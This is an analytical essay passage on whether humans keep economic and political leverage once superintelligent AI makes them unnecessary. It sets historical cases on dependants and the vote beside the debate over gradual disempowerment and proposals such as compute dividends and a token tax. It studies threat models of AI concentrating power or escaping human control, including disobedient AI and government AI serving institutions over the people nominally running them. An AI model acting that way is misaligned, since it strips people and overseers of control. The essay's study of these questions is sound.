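Older people vote more than anyone else. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. The demographer Samuel Preston pointed out in 1984 that, of America's two groups of dependants, children had replaced the old as the poorer. Between 1970 and 1982, the poverty rate fell from 24% to 15% among people over 65 and rose from 16% to 23% among children under 14. Preston thought older people's votes were part of the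 reason, although the rise in single-parent families also made more children poor.

Better evidence comes from the American states that gave women the vote at different times before 1920. In a 2008 study, the economist Grant Miller compared what changed in each state after women gained the vote with what changed in states where they hadn't yet. Spending on public health rose by about a third within a year or so, and child mortality fell by 8% to 15%. States that were growing more generous anyway might also have been quicker to let women vote, but that wouldn't easily explain why spending jumped when it did. The children benefited without gaining any leverage themselves, after some of the adults who cared about them gained it.

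A change in voting technology had a similar effect in Brazil. Paper ballots were so hard to fill in that many poorly educated people cast invalid votes. In 1998 towns above a certain size switched to electronic machines with pictures of the candidates, and Thomas Fujiwara compared towns just above and just below the cut-off. The machines added about 11 percentage points to the share of votes that counted, and later results from the full switch linked them to more spending on healthcare and fewer underweight babies among less educated mothers. This is hard to explain with a theory in which only economic usefulness matters, because these voters were no more useful to employers than before. However, the gains depended heavily on these people having the vote and having it counted.

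The Nazi government turned against dependants. Its propaganda presented disabled people as a cost, and between January 1940 and August 1941 doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 patients. Protests by relatives and by Clemens von Galen, the bishop of Münster, helped bring the gassing programme to an official halt, because the regime needed a loyal public in wartime. Staff then went on killing patients more discreetly, with drugs and starvation.

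The owners of a superintelligent AI would presumably protect their own families and friends, but nearly everyone else would be a stranger to them. Foreign aid gives a rough idea of what strangers with little leverage receive. The main donor governments gave about 0.33% of their national income in 2024. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger and its owners gave away the same fraction, each of eight billion people would get about $45,000 a year. With an economy only ten times larger, they would each get about $450. Even $45,000 would be enough only if the price of land and food hadn't risen along with output.

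### The dispute over gradual disempowerment

Davidson's main criticism in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding all the power. If AI is obedient, he argues, all the income from machines goes to their human owners, who can use truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were losing control. The few leading companies and countries should also be able to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which obedient AI leaves every human powerless is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

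Kulveit replied that people can formally own something without really controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. He expects government AI to serve the institution more than the people who nominally run it. He also thinks money won't protect people's culture, because culture shapes what they want to spend it on. Another defender of the paper added that property matters more once wages are gone, because somebody who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

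The comparison with kings is weak because, as another participant in the debate pointed out, the British crown did not lose its power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave up power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James. This looks more like a takeover followed by surrender than a gradual process that nobody intended.

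Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, goes further than Kulveit and explains how even the owners might lose out. He imagines that programmers have solved the problem of making AI do what they want, and that lightly regulated firms compete to grow. A firm grows out of the earnings it keeps, which are

earnings kept = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes.

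Firms that pay less to workers, owners and governments can grow faster, so over time they would dominate. Pueyo concludes that companies with no effective owners, or owned only by other companies, would probably outcompete those that pay dividends to people.

The logic is sound, but the process might be slow. Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 30% a year on their capital. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other pays a fifth of them to its owners and so grows by 24%. The first firm is 2.6 times as large as the second after 20 years and about 11 times as large after 50. The owners would therefore have decades to notice and change the law, provided they still control the government. Non-profit firms have also had the opportunity to take over the economy, and they haven't. Davidson therefore seems right that obedient AI is more likely to leave a few people in charge than to leave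 nobody in charge, though almost everyone else would be little better off.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's account for including only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, the scenario shows a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have usually formed movements and changed course, often in response to what they expected to happen. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval before AI itself does. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

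This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable. But the Luddites fought back and lost, while the workers who won concessions mostly had something to withhold. Davidson suggests waiting to address much of the problem until it appears, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it. That would make sense if people kept their power to respond, but if Kulveit is right, they would lose that power as they came to understand the problem.

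### Substitutes for lost leverage

Drago and Laine want to keep people economically relevant by building AI that assists them instead of replacing them, and by spreading control of it widely. This might help for a while, but it can't work indefinitely with a superintelligence. Other proposals accept that people will stop being useful and try to give them something else instead.

In 2024 Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a share of an AI system's computing capacity that they could use, sell or give away. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state-owned companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of businessmen ended up owning much of the economy. A rule against selling would prevent that, but people would then depend entirely on whoever runs the AI system to pay them.

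Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a deficit, cut the payment roughly in half to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that he could do this because residents had no automatic right to the money. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible. A dividend from compute would also be safest where voters could still remove a government that withheld it.

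Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens that language models read and write. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe ten cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. The country where people used the AI would collect the money, so countries without data centres would receive revenue too. The firms that rent out computing power would count the tokens. If they couldn't get a reliable count, they would charge a standard amount based on average use, and if that failed too, they would inspect the model itself.

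The tax has two weaknesses as a replacement for leverage. An AI company that owned its own data centres would have to audit itself. The tax also applies only to final customers, to avoid discouraging investment, so trade between businesses would escape it. Drago and Laine expect more and more economic activity to circulate without ever reaching a human consumer. Irwin and colleagues say they address only an earlier stage, when people are still the main consumers. They want governments to pass the tax while governments still have an incentive to, and acknowledge that the countries that dominate AI might veto it.

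A constitution could guarantee everyone an income and a vote, and make both hard to repeal, but the guarantees would still have to be enforced. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying the vote because of race. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, southern states got round it with measures such as literacy tests and poll taxes. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment was in force throughout, and the South still depended on Black workers. Black southerners got the vote back only after a mass movement persuaded Congress to pass the Voting Rights Act of 1965, under which federal officials were sent to register them.
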